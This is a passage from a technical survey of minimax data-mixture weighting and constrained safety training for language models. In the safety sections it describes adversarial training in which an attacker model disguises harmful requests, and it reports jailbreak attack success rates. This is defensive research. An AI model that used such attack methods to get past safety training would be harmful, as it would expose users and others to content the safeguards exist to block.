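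DoReMi is also the only early study here that shows the weights during training, with plots for the 280-million and 1-billion-parameter runs. Some sources start with very high weights that fall within 50,000 steps, and the weights are much more stable for the remaining 150,000. This is evidence against a slow, wide rotation late in training, but the plots could hide a fast one because the curves are moving averages in which each new value counts for 1%. If the averaging uses every step, a cycle of 1,000 steps would appear at 85% of its true height, and a cycle of 31 steps at only 5%.

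The early swing affects the final mix because the average includes it. For example, if a source had a weight of 0.5 for the first 50,000 steps and 0.02 afterwards, its average would be 0.14 over 200,000 steps but 0.26 over 100,000. The averaged weights therefore depend on the whole run and may not be close to the weights at a saddle point.

The weights also depend on the size of the proxy model. One web source got 61% of the weight with the 280-million-parameter proxy but only 12% with the 1-billion-parameter proxy. With the larger proxy, a different collection of web pages got the most weight, at 33%. Xie and colleagues think there may be several good sets of weights. Both sets improved the 8-billion-parameter model, though the set from the smaller proxy worked better.

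On a second dataset, the researchers repeated the procedure, each time training the reference model on the weights from the previous round. The weights could have cycled, but they barely changed between the second and third rounds. The weight on web pages, for instance, rose from 44% to 51% and stayed there. This suggests that the loop had settled, although it is a single case and doesn't show whether the weights cycled within each round.

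A successor, *DOGE*, also learns the mix on a small model but drops the worst-context objective. At each step, it chooses the weights that should most reduce the *average* loss over the target sources. It needs one small model instead of two, and its results depend less on that model's size. It removes the usual cause of rotation, a second player that raises the loss, but it also no longer focuses on the worst source.

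### Extrapolated weights in pre-training

The most recent test, by Cao and colleagues in 2026, is the only one here that uses a method related to optimistic updates. They tried the weight update from their single-neuron algorithm, with its extrapolation and penalty, on Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters made by cutting down a larger one.

Cao and colleagues continued pre-training the model on six sources of text. The baseline adjusted the weight on each source during training with an exponentiated update. They call this baseline DoReMi, but it comes from the Sheared LLaMA project and uses the current weights instead of an average. They changed only the rule for updating the weights, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

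After 92.4 million tokens of training, the model's average accuracy over 11 tasks was 49.87% with the new rule and 48.91% with the baseline. The new rule also led at most earlier checkpoints, by 0.04 to 0.96 points. At 33.6 million tokens, it had reached an accuracy that the baseline needed at least 1.5 times as much training to match.

Most of the final lead comes from one task, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, where the new rule raised accuracy from 56.39% to 63.64%. Without BoolQ, the lead falls from 0.96 points to 0.34. Of the other ten tasks, the new rule did better on five, worse on four and the same on one. Cao and colleagues call the experiment a preliminary exploration, which seems right. It also introduces the extrapolation and the penalty at the same time, so it can't show which of them helped.

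The run is too short to test whether extrapolation stops rotation. The Sheared LLaMA software changes the weights only when it evaluates the model. In this run it did so every 8.4 million tokens, which allowed about 11 updates. In the straight-line problem at $h=0.1$, eleven alternating steps with optimistic weights would complete about a third of a lap around the saddle point and reduce the distance to it by only a fifth.

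## How often the worst context changes in language-model training

In late 2026, two teams published counts of how often the worst context changed while they trained language models. The earlier experiments lacked such counts. One team treats the changes as real and tries to follow them quickly, while the other treats most of them as noise and tries to stop them from changing the weights.

### Two counts of switching

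Zang and colleagues counted how often the worst data source changed during three kinds of training, using models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example answers, preference optimisation teaches it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers. The researchers tracked an exponential moving average of each source's loss (or reward, in reinforcement learning) and counted a switch whenever a different source became the worst.

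| Training | Sources in the main runs | Mean switches per 1,000 steps | Range across experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 | 41 | 3–124 |
| Preference optimisation | 3 | 31 | 13–53 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 or 4 | 20 | 0–32 |

On average, the worst source changed about every 24 steps in supervised fine-tuning and every 50 in reinforcement learning. Each run may have had only a few switches. If each batch held 64 examples, a fine-tuning run of 32,000 examples would take 500 steps and have about 20 switches. A reinforcement-learning run of 6,400 or 10,000 examples would take 100 or 156 steps and have two or three.

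Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) report far more frequent switching in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter student model to imitate three teachers, one each for mathematics, code and instruction following. The student writes answers in each domain, and the loss for that domain is the average difference, over a batch, between the student's prediction for each token and the teacher's. Under standard group DRO, the worst domain changed 52 times in 145 steps, or about 360 times per 1,000.

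Noise probably caused many of these changes. On 54% of the steps outside large spikes, the gap between the worst domain and the runner-up was less than one standard deviation of the noise. If that refers to the noise in one domain's loss, two exactly tied domains with independent, normal noise would show a gap that small on 52% of steps. They would swap places about 72 times in 145 steps, more than the 52 changes in the log. So noise could account for all the changes, though this doesn't prove that it did.

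The two teams' rates aren't comparable, mainly because of smoothing. Suppose two contexts have the same true loss, and a moving average gives the latest measurement a weight of $a$. The chance that noise changes their order at any one step is then

$$\frac{\arccos(1-a)}{\pi}.$$

The table shows how many switches noise alone would produce.

| Weight on the latest loss | Switches per 1,000 steps, two tied contexts | Three tied contexts |
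|---|---|---|
| 100% (no smoothing) | 500 | 667 |
| 10% | 144 | 209 |
| 3% | 78 | 115 |
| 1% | 45 | 67 |

Chen and colleagues tested a group DRO rule that uses the loss from a single batch, without smoothing. Zang and colleagues don't say how strongly they smoothed the losses for their counts. With two sources and 500 steps, the formula for their sampler would give the latest loss a weight of about 3%. At that setting, if the two sources were tied, noise would make the worst source switch 78 times per 1,000 steps, nearly twice the average they found in supervised fine-tuning.

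### Following the worst source

Zang and colleagues have better evidence that some of the changes are real. The lasting crossover mentioned in the first section came from their run on two sets of puzzles, Countdown and Arc. The model did worse on Countdown at first and on Arc later. They compared two ways of choosing which set to train on. One was Exp3, a version of exponentiated weights for cases where each step reveals only the loss of the chosen source. It kept favouring Countdown well after the crossover because its running total still included the earlier losses. The other, their own sampler, moved to Arc soon after the crossover.

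That sampler gives each source $k$ a score and picks the source with the highest one. The score is

$$\hat\mu_k+\frac{c}{\sqrt{N_k}},$$

where $\hat\mu_k$ is an average of the source's past losses that discounts old ones, $N_k$ is the number of times the sampler has picked the source, discounted in the same way, and $c$ controls how much it explores. If the sampler neglects a source, $N_k$ shrinks and the score rises. With a discount factor of 0.97, an $N_k$ of 10 falls to 2.2 after 50 steps without a sample, and the second term slightly more than doubles. Eventually the sampler tries the source again and gets a fresh measurement of its loss.

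The discounting should also make rotation less likely, as a moving average did in the straight-line problem.

In practice, Zang and colleagues add random noise to the scores so that each batch mixes several sources, and they sample more evenly early in training. To reduce the delay from smoothing, they also replace the moving average with twice that average minus its own moving average. This removes the lag when a loss changes at a steady rate, but it raises the standard deviation of the noise in the estimate by about 60% when the smoothing is strong.

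The table gives accuracy on the worst source at the end of training.

| Training and model | Uniform sampling | Exp3 | Discounted sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.15% | 27.54% | 28.52% |
| Fine-tuning, Llama3.1-8B | 22.07% | 23.24% | 24.22% |
| Preferences, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.76% | 77.78% | 79.33% |
| Preferences, Llama3.2-3B | 73.79% | 71.37% | 77.42% |
| Reinforcement learning on puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.89% | 21.70% | 21.81% |
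| Reinforcement learning on common-sense questions, GLM4-9B | 77.91% | 79.07% | 84.88% |

The discounted sampler beat both alternatives in every row, but some of the leads are small. The GLM4-9B scores are all multiples of 1/86, which suggests the worst category had only 86 test questions. In that case, the 5.8-point lead over Exp3 would come from five questions. The sampler also lowered average accuracy in both fine-tuning rows, for example from 39.36% to 37.89% with Qwen2.5-7B.

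Only the comparison with uniform sampling on Qwen2.5-3B used three random seeds. The discounted sampler scored higher with all three, by an average of 2.57 points with a standard deviation of 1.04. A paired t-test on these differences gives a p-value of about 0.05, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

Two other methods did better in one row each. Fixed weights reached 80.24% on Llama3.2-3B but only 75.00% on Qwen2.5-3B, worse than uniform sampling. The resampling method from *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) scored 80.25% on Qwen2.5-3B.

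### Comparing each task with a specialist

AutoMixAlign, a method for preference optimisation, corrects for tasks with naturally high losses. Corrado and colleagues first train a specialist model on each task and record its loss on every training example. They then train one general model on its excess loss over the specialist, counting negative values as zero, as in DoReMi. An example therefore stops affecting training once the general model matches the specialist on it.

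The *reweighting* version draws equal amounts of data from every task and multiplies the losses by exponentiated weights, while the *resampling* version uses the weights to decide how much data to draw from each task. The convergence theorem for resampling relies on the regret argument, so it covers only losses averaged over the run.

The researchers tested both versions on a 7-billion-parameter model with three combinations of tasks. The scores are benchmark averages from one trained model per method.

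| Tasks | All data pooled | Equal sampling | Averaged specialists | AutoMixAlign, reweighting | AutoMixAlign, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, coding | 35.1 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 41.8 | 40.2 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 49.4 | 53.2 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| All three | 51.0 | 45.0 | 51.5 | 54.4 | 53.2 |

With all three tasks, reweighting had the best average, but 4.1% of its responses on the toxicity test were toxic, compared with 0.2% for resampling and 0.1% when the researchers pooled the data.

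Another experiment shows why reweighting and resampling can differ. The researchers combined one safety dataset of 10,000 examples with ten copies of a coding dataset of 250 examples, and treated each copy as a separate task. Reweighting drew only one example in eleven from the safety data, about 1,100 in total, and the share of non-toxic responses never rose above 90%. Resampling drew more safety data, and the share soon reached almost 100%. Duplicates like these would also inflate any count of how often the worst context changes. With ten identical contexts and no smoothing, noise would change which one ranked worst on 90% of steps.

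The weights in AutoMixAlign seem to settle. In the run on helpfulness and coding, the resampling version first put more weight on helpfulness, which had the larger excess loss, then raised the weight on coding as the gap narrowed. At the end, helpfulness still had slightly more excess loss and weight.

This may be partly because the resampling algorithm divides each task's excess loss by the task's weight before applying the exponentiated update. In Exp3, this division compensates for how rarely tasks with low weights are sampled. But if every batch contains examples from both tasks, the division pulls the weights towards values proportional to the tasks' excess losses, where they stop changing. It also makes the influence of old losses fade. Minimising the sum of the *squared* excess losses would give the same proportions, and that objective has no second player, so training on it can't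 rotate. This can't be the whole explanation, because the weights behaved similarly in the reweighting version, which doesn't divide by the weights.

Corrado and colleagues also averaged the weights over a run and trained again with those averages fixed. With all three tasks, fixed weights did almost as well as changing ones for reweighting (an average score of 54.1, compared with 54.4) but worse for resampling (50.7, compared with 53.2).

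The method's main extra computation is training the specialists, which doubles the number of training steps. The discounted sampler needs no extra models, and in Zang and colleagues' tests it took 21.94 seconds per step, compared with 21.90 for uniform sampling.

### How one spike can fix the weights

Besides frequent switching, Chen and colleagues found a problem with standard group DRO that they call *lock-in*. At one point in the run, the loss on code rose to about 30 times its typical level within a dozen steps. The weight on code went from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high until the end of training, even though code was no longer the worst domain.

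The running total explains why the weight didn't come back down. Chen and colleagues divide each loss by its initial level and use a step size of 0.03. Moving code's weight from 0.30 to 0.56 means raising the logarithm of the ratio between it and the combined weight of the other two domains by about 1.09. If the other two domains had equal losses, code's loss must have exceeded theirs by a total of about 36 times the initial level. If their losses then stayed above code's by a tenth of the initial level, the weight would take about 360 steps to return to 0.30, more than twice the length of the run.

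So the weights can be nearly stuck while the worst context changes constantly. Ordinary noise pushes the weights in both directions, so it mostly cancels out, but a single large spike does not.

Noise in the measured loss can also make the domain weights drift steadily. Chen and colleagues model the noise as a random factor that multiplies the true loss, and the factor's logarithm averages zero. The factor itself then averages more than one, so noisier domains gain weight. For example, if the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.3, the measured loss is about 4.6% too high on average. Over 150 steps at the initial loss level, this would raise the domain's weight by about 23% relative to a domain with no noise.

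### Damping the noise

Chen and colleagues' alternative makes three corrections to the scheduler, which sets the mix of training data every ten steps.

1. **Require evidence that exceeds the noise.** The scheduler estimates how noisy its scores are and moves the mix towards equal shares when the differences are small. If no score exceeds one standard error, a domain's share can change by at most 0.175 in one update, before the third correction.
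2. **Limit the effect of spikes.** It clips each new loss to between 0.61 and 1.65 times the median of the previous five. It also recomputes the mix from recent losses at every update instead of adding to the previous weights.
3. **Compare each domain with its own best.** The worst domain is the one whose loss has risen most, in proportion, from its lowest level so far. This can at most double the domain's share.

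The clipping mainly protects against brief spikes, because a lasting change moves the median and is no longer clipped after three steps. In the run with lock-in, the loss stayed unusual long enough that clipping would probably have let through much of the rise. Recomputing the mix would have helped more, since it lets the effect fade once the losses return to normal.

The corrected scheduler is no longer a pure worst-context method, because before the third correction it gives more data to domains that both have a large gap to close and are improving quickly. The accompanying theorems limit how far noise and spikes can move the mix, but don't show that the worst loss converges to its lowest achievable value.

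Here are the results from three runs of each method:

| Benchmark | Fixed mix | Standard group DRO | Corrected scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 23.25 | 23.85 | 26.72 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 23.30 | 24.69 | 26.09 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 21.42 | 23.37 | 23.79 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 21.30 | 22.07 | 23.01 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 72.41 | 73.97 | 74.74 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 21.03 | 23.42 | 23.08 |

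Standard group DRO beat the fixed mix on all six benchmarks despite its switching and lock-in. However, the fixed mix drew about half of its prompts from instruction following, while group DRO drew only a fifth, so the changing weights may not explain the better scores. The comparison between group DRO and the corrected scheduler has a similar weakness, because group DRO reweights the losses while the scheduler changes how much data the student is trained on. Chen and colleagues also chose the best of four checkpoints using the same benchmarks, which could hide a cycle.

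They then removed the corrections one at a time. Without the noise correction, the average over the six benchmarks fell by 0.6 points, and without the clipping it fell by 0.3. Without the third correction, it fell by only 0.02, because a one-point gain on IFEval almost cancelled small losses elsewhere. These figures are rough because each compares a single run with a three-run average, but they suggest that most of the benefit came from handling noise better and very little from protecting the worst domain.

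Chen and colleagues also test whether large changes in the mix are due to noise. They make 100 copies of the losses recorded during a run, shuffle the short-term fluctuations in each copy, and rerun the scheduler on them. If a large change reappears in fewer than half of the copies, they attribute it to noise. They applied this test to D³-MOPD, an earlier scheduler that follows learning progress instead of the worst domain. It made seven large changes in 14 updates, and they attributed five of them to noise. Late in the run, the share of mathematics jumped back and forth between 0.175 and 0.651. The corrected scheduler made no large changes.

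The damping that Chen and colleagues chose was the weakest they tried that removed every large change on one recorded run. Doubling the damping roughly halved the largest change in a single update, but they judged the result too sluggish.

### Tracking or damping

The two teams agree on more than their descriptions suggest. Both drop the running total that exponentiated weights rely on, and both smooth or clip the losses. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that fast tracking makes their sampler more sensitive to short-term variation. The teams disagree mainly about how much evidence a sampler needs before it changes what it samples.

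Whether to track the worst context closely or damp the changes depends on how much harm a mistake does. Confusing two nearly tied contexts for a single step does little harm, which favours tracking when each decision affects only one small batch. In Chen and colleagues' setup, each decision lasts for ten steps of 1,024 prompts. If a domain's share of the prompts mistakenly jumped from 0.175 to 0.651, about 4,900 prompts would go to the wrong domain, so damping makes more sense there.

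Too much damping delays the response to a real deterioration. The change at the crossover between Arc and Countdown lasted, so a more heavily damped sampler would have spent longer on the wrong puzzles. Neither team has tested its method in the other's setting.

### Whether these logs show rotation

With two contexts, each full rotation changes the worst context twice. The switching rates that Zang and colleagues found in supervised fine-tuning would therefore fit rotations of anywhere from 16 to 667 steps. They would also fit noise and real crossovers equally well. A breakdown by sampler would help, but the published counts don't include one. Under uniform sampling the sampling weights stay fixed, so any switching there must have a cause other than rotation.

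The 52 changes that Chen and colleagues counted almost certainly did not come from a rotation. At two changes per lap, they would imply 26 laps of less than six steps each, and the weights moved far too slowly for that. Even if the gap between two domains' losses were as large as the initial loss, the ratio between their weights would change by only 3% per step. A slow rotation could also have been present, but 145 steps may be too few to reveal it. A lap takes about 420 steps in the straight-line problem with the same step size for the weights and a matching one for the model.

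A third log looks more like rotation. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on several reasoning tasks, including Arc and Countdown. With a strict worst-task objective, the weight on the worst task quickly rose to nearly 1 and stayed there until another task became worse. The weight kept shifting between tasks, but Countdown got almost none after the first few steps.

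Rotation would produce large swings in the task weights, but so would a rule that overreacts to each change of the worst task. Telling the two apart would require checking whether each task's weight peaks after its loss does, as happens under rotation.

Ramesh and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles an optimistic update. They adjust each task's weight according to its reward plus a multiple of its latest improvement, so a task gains weight if its reward is low or has stopped improving. They present this as a way to stop the weights from collapsing onto one task, not as a cure for rotation.

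Their full method raised worst-task accuracy by 16 to 28 percentage points over GRPO, the standard algorithm they started from, and by 6 points over a stronger baseline. The weights may not account for all of this gain, because the method also adjusts the sampling so that each task contributes its intended share of useful prompts. A prompt gives GRPO no training signal when all of the model's answers get the same reward, and this happens more often on some tasks than on others. Zang and colleagues tested an adapted version of the weight rule without this adjustment, and it beat plain Exp3 in only three of seven comparisons.

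## Safety training with constraints and with attackers

Safety teams often set limits instead of minimizing the worst loss. For example, they may want the most helpful model whose average harmfulness score stays below a threshold. The usual way to train with such a limit creates a game much like the one between the model and the context weights.

### How a limit becomes a multiplier

Let $f(\theta)$ be the loss on the main task, $C(\theta)$ the cost to be limited, and $d$ the limit. The standard method multiplies the violation by a non-negative number $\mu$, the *multiplier*, and adds it to the loss:

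$$\min_\theta\max_{\mu\ge0}\; f(\theta)+\mu\,(C(\theta)-d).$$

The model takes steps downhill, while the multiplier follows

$$\mu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\mu+\gamma\,(C(\theta)-d)\big).$$

While the cost is over the limit, the multiplier rises, and the model has more to gain by lowering the cost. Once the cost is under the limit, the multiplier falls. Like an exponentiated context weight, the multiplier depends on a running total of past results. Dividing the objective by $1+\mu$ turns the objective into a weighted average, with weight $\mu/(1+\mu)$ on the cost and $1/(1+\mu)$ on the task.

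This game can rotate too. In the straight-line problem, suppose a developer minimises the loss in context A, $1-x$, and limits the loss in context B, $1+x$, to 1. The objective is then $1-x+\mu x$, and the saddle point is $x=0$ with $\mu=1$. Simultaneous steps of size $h$ in $x$ and $\mu$ multiply the squared distance from this point by $1+h^2$, so training spirals outwards.

Unlike context weights, multipliers have no upper bound. If no model can meet all the limits, training can't settle. Suppose the developer limits both losses in the straight-line problem to 0.9. The two violations add up to 0.2 at every $x$, so the sum of the multipliers grows by at least $0.2\gamma$ every step. Proxy-boosting also sets limits, but its weights can't grow like this because they sum to one.

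### Oscillating multipliers in simulated robots

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trained simulated robots to reach goals while limiting their contact with hazards. With the standard multiplier, hazard contact oscillated, or overshot the limit and settled slowly, in most of the environments they tried. In a run they plot, the multiplier lags hazard contact by a quarter of a cycle. Rotation produces this lag, so it is stronger evidence of rotation than the switching counts from language models.

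They point out that the standard update is what engineers call an *integral controller*, which reacts to accumulated error. Their remedy adds two more terms. With $\Delta_t=C_t-d$ for the violation at step $t$, the multiplier becomes

$$\mu_t=\max\Big(0,\;K_I\sum_{s\le t}\Delta_s+K_P\,\Delta_t+K_D\max(0,\,C_t-C_{t-1})\Big).$$

The $K_P$ term responds to the current violation, and the $K_D$ term responds to a rising cost even before it reaches the limit. (In practice they also keep the running total from going below zero.)

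The first two terms are closely related to the optimistic update. Without the $K_D$ term, and as long as the multiplier stays above zero, each step changes it by

$$K_I\,\Delta_t+K_P\,(\Delta_t-\Delta_{t-1}).$$

If $K_P$ and $K_I$ are equal, this is an optimistic update of the multiplier. Stooke and colleagues made $K_P$ much larger than $K_I$, for example 1 compared with 0.01, which avoids the weak damping that optimistic updates give when steps are small. In the straight-line problem at $h=0.01$, with the weights moving first, the swings take about 3,500 steps to halve if the coefficients are equal and about 69 if $K_P$ is 50 times as large as $K_I$.

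On a task with a four-legged robot, adding the $K_P$ term reduced most of the oscillation to the noise level over a wide range of settings, and the robot still earned high rewards. Raising $K_I$ alone also made the oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared. The straight-line problem suggests why. If a run starts at $x=0$ with the wrong weights, quadrupling the step size of the weights halves both the length of a lap and the swing in $x$, because the weights correct the model before it has moved far. But in the robot experiments, a very large $K_I$ made the multiplier jump between extremes and lowered the final rewards.

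*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a different method for safe reinforcement learning, reports no significant difference between this controller and a standard multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, the average cost during training was 13.7 with the controller and 16.7 without it, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with it and at least 64 without it. These figures are total costs, so they don't show whether either method oscillated.

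### Optimistic updates for language models

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, apply optimistic updates to language models with safety limits. Their objective is the expected reward for helpfulness minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, with a minimum expected score for each safety requirement. The algorithm keeps a current policy (the model's probabilities for each response), current multipliers, and a prediction of each. Every round has four steps:

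1. Predict the next policy from the current one, using the last predicted multipliers.
2. Predict the next multipliers from the current ones, using the safety scores of the last predicted policy.
3. Update the current policy, using the new predicted multipliers.
4. Update the current multipliers, using the safety scores of the new predicted policy.

They prove that the last policy and multipliers converge to the saddle point at a geometric rate. The theorem assumes bounded rewards, exact updates over all possible policies, some policy that meets every requirement by a margin, and a reference model that gives every response at least some minimum probability.

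For neural networks, the theorem guarantees convergence only to within some distance of the saddle point. Errors from individual updates add up, and if the distance shrinks by 0.1% per round, their total effect can reach 2,000 times that of a single round's error. The bound also depends on the probability of the least likely response. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and the least likely responses are far less probable than that. The theorem therefore gives little indication of how close a real language model would get to the saddle point.

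### A problem with two responses

Li and colleagues illustrate the method on a problem with only two possible responses. The first earns a reward of 1 but is unsafe, and the second earns 0. The policy may give the unsafe response a probability of at most 0.3, which is the probability the reference policy gives it. With $\beta$ set to 0.05, the best policy is the reference policy, and the best multiplier is 1. With a step size of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier, their plot shows that the optimistic method converges and the plain one does not.

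However, whether the plain method fails depends on the order of the updates. Let $s$ be the log-odds of the unsafe response minus their value at the optimum, and let $v=\mu-1$. Near the saddle point, simultaneous updates with a multiplier step of $\gamma$ are approximately

$$s_{t+1}=0.97\,s_t-0.6\,v_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+0.21\,\gamma\,s_t.$$

The 0.97 comes from the divergence penalty ($1-0.6\times0.05$), and the 0.21 is $0.3\times0.7$, the rate at which the probability changes with its log-odds. Each step multiplies the squared size of the swings by $0.97+0.126\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.6$ this factor is 1.046, so training diverges. It converges when $\gamma$ is below about 0.24.

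If the multiplier instead responds to the policy's new value, the factor is 0.97 and plain training converges at $\gamma=0.6$. The same linear approximation gives the rates for the optimistic versions, none of which are in the paper:

| Method, with both steps at 0.6 | Average change in the swings per step |
|---|---|
| Plain, simultaneous | grow 2.3% |
| Plain, alternating | shrink 1.5% |
| Optimistic multiplier only, simultaneous | shrink 1.3% |
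| Optimistic multiplier only, alternating | shrink 5.4% |
| Li and colleagues' full algorithm | shrink 5.8% |

The failure in the plot therefore fits simultaneous updates. But the general framework in the same paper measures the safety score on the *updated* policy, so its updates alternate. Optimism still helps with alternating updates, cutting the time the swings take to halve from about 46 steps to 12. However, a developer whose multiplier oscillates could first try changing the update order or taking smaller steps.

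These simpler remedies work because the divergence penalty adds curvature to the model's objective. The linear game that Li and colleagues use to motivate their method has no such penalty.

### The test on a 7-billion-parameter model

Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 27,000 prompts, with one helpfulness reward and one safety requirement. They updated the policy in the usual way and applied the optimistic update only to the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps the multiplier positive. In practice, the method is therefore close to Stooke and colleagues' controller with equal coefficients.

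The experiments used step sizes chosen to be large enough to make the standard method unstable. In the plots, the optimistic version meets the safety requirement with competitive rewards, while the standard version ends up less safe. The optimistic version also scored better on both helpfulness and safety in a separate evaluation, although the scores came from the same two reward models used for training.

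This is encouraging evidence that a change that takes very little compute can make training more robust to large steps. It doesn't show how much the change helps when developers have tuned the step size well. The experiment also doesn't test several safety requirements at once, where fixing one could break another, even though the theorem covers that case. It doesn't test the full algorithm either, because the policy update wasn't optimistic.

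### Solving for the multipliers first

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid the game altogether. With a divergence penalty, the best policy for any given multipliers has a known formula:

$$\pi_\mu(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)+\sum_j\mu_jh_j(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Here $r$ is the helpfulness reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $h_j$ is its score on safety requirement $j$ minus the required level. Substituting this policy into the objective leaves a function of the multipliers alone,

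$$D(\mu)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r+\sum_j\mu_jh_j}{\beta}\Big).$$

This function is convex and has one variable per requirement. A developer can estimate it by scoring a sample of the reference model's responses, then minimise it without training the language model. The developer then trains the model once with the resulting multipliers fixed. Huang and colleagues note that the approach also covers the worst-group objective for people with different preferences, provided there is a divergence penalty.

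Small errors in a fixed multiplier can matter, as they can with other fixed weights. In the problem with two responses, a multiplier of 0.9 instead of 1 raises the probability of the unsafe response from 30% to 76%, and a multiplier of 1.1 lowers it to 5.5%. The policy is this sensitive because $\beta$ is small. Training can correct such an error only if the multiplier keeps adjusting. The trained network may also fail to reach the policy in the formula.

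Huang and colleagues tested the predictions on the same Alpaca model, using one safety requirement at eight levels of strictness, and the measured improvements in safety were fairly close to the predicted ones. They estimated the multipliers from 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the estimated multiplier tended to be too high for strict requirements, which would make the model safer but less helpful than intended. They, too, left tests with several requirements to future work.

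### Training against an attacker

These methods all use a fixed list of requirements, whereas in adversarial training a second language model keeps producing new contexts. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker and a defender together. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request without changing its intent. The defender should help with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones, ideally by offering safe information on a related subject.

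They argue against a zero-sum game because an attacker that wins whenever the defender does badly could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. They instead reward the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so the attacker has to disguise each kind of request as the other. They also use separate models for the attacker and defender, because a model that writes good attacks would be unsafe as a defender.

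The theorems on rotation in zero-sum games don't apply directly to this game, which in theory shouldn't need to cycle. If the defender could choose its response to each prompt independently, its best response to a given prompt wouldn't depend on how often the attacker used that prompt. Divergence penalties on both sides also make the equilibrium unique. But a real network can't treat prompts independently, so learning to handle a new attack may change its responses to earlier ones.

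To stabilise training, Paulus and colleagues generate prompts and responses from moving averages of the two models' parameters, and keep the averaged models at the end. Their judge compares pairs of responses instead of scoring each separately. The table shows how often attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on two benchmarks. Self-RedTeam is an earlier method in which one model plays both roles in a zero-sum game, and GRPO is the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm from the previous section.

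| Training method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% |
| Paulus and colleagues' main method | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| With an attacker that doesn't improve | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| With separate scores instead of comparisons | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| Without moving averages | 19.9% | 49.5% |
| GRPO version | 14.9% | 22.3% |
| GRPO version with moving averages | 33.6% | 55.6% |

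The defender also resisted attacks tailored to it. Two automated methods that search for readable prompts succeeded on 7.2% and 10.0% of requests, compared with 45.0% and 48.8% against the original model. A third method, which produces unreadable text, succeeded on 25.3%, slightly more than against Self-RedTeam.

Removing the moving averages did far more damage than using an attacker that never improves. But adding them to the GRPO version made it much worse, so the results don't consistently support the idea that averaging prevents a cycle. Paulus and colleagues think that without averaging, the models may overfit to recent changes. If their decay rate of 0.95 has its usual meaning, the average covers only about 20 steps, too few to cancel a slow rotation.

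They also tested the defender against their own trained attacker from the same point in training. Its attacks succeeded on 11.3% of requests. Attackers saved earlier would have been a better test for cycling, because they could show whether the defender had lost its resistance to old attacks.

### Do different harms conflict?

Wide gaps in safety between subjects, like those Bugaud found, don't show that the subjects conflict. Some evidence suggests that different kinds of harm are easier to reduce together than separately.

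Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the parameters a model needs to produce harmful answers. They estimated how much harder each harmful answer would be to produce with a given parameter set to zero. They then removed the parameters that mattered most for harmful answers, except those also important for ordinary tasks.

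Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) made harmful answers much less common, even under strong attacks. The model mostly kept its general abilities, with the largest drop in following instructions.

The parameters were largely the same for different kinds of harm. When Orgad and colleagues chose them using only malware requests, removing them also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The parameters for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, but harmful answers shared almost none with trivia questions. Harmful and ordinary abilities were more separate in aligned models than in models without safety training.

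So at least one change to a model reduces many harms at once, which makes cycling between those harms less likely. Cycling is still possible, because ordinary training changes far more parameters and may not reach this solution. Further training on a few harmful examples also largely restored the harmful answers.

### Different wordings of the same request

Contexts can also be different ways of asking for the same thing. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, group several versions of each request, including multiple-choice questions and disguised requests, and count a group as correct only if the model responds correctly to every version. On a set of new safety requests, GPT-5.2 responded correctly to 85% of the individual prompts but got only 26% of the groups right.

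A natural remedy is to penalise differences between contexts, but this can backfire. With two contexts, adding $c$ times the variance of the losses to their average gives

$$\frac{L_1+L_2}{2}+\frac c4(L_1-L_2)^2.$$

Its gradient puts a weight of $\tfrac12+\tfrac c2(L_1-L_2)$ on the first context and the rest on the second. If the first context's loss is lower by more than $1/c$, its weight is negative, so training pushes its loss up. The worst-context objective never does this, because raising the smaller loss can't lower the larger one.

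Wang and colleagues therefore use the versions with checkable answers as an *anchor*. Their penalty pulls performance on the other versions towards the anchor's level but does not act on the anchor. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a mix of safety, moral reasoning and mathematics. The table shows the share of safety groups that each model handled correctly.

| Training | Requests like those in training | New kinds of request |
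|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 71.2% | 13.7% |
| With the variance penalty | 35.4% | 8.8% |
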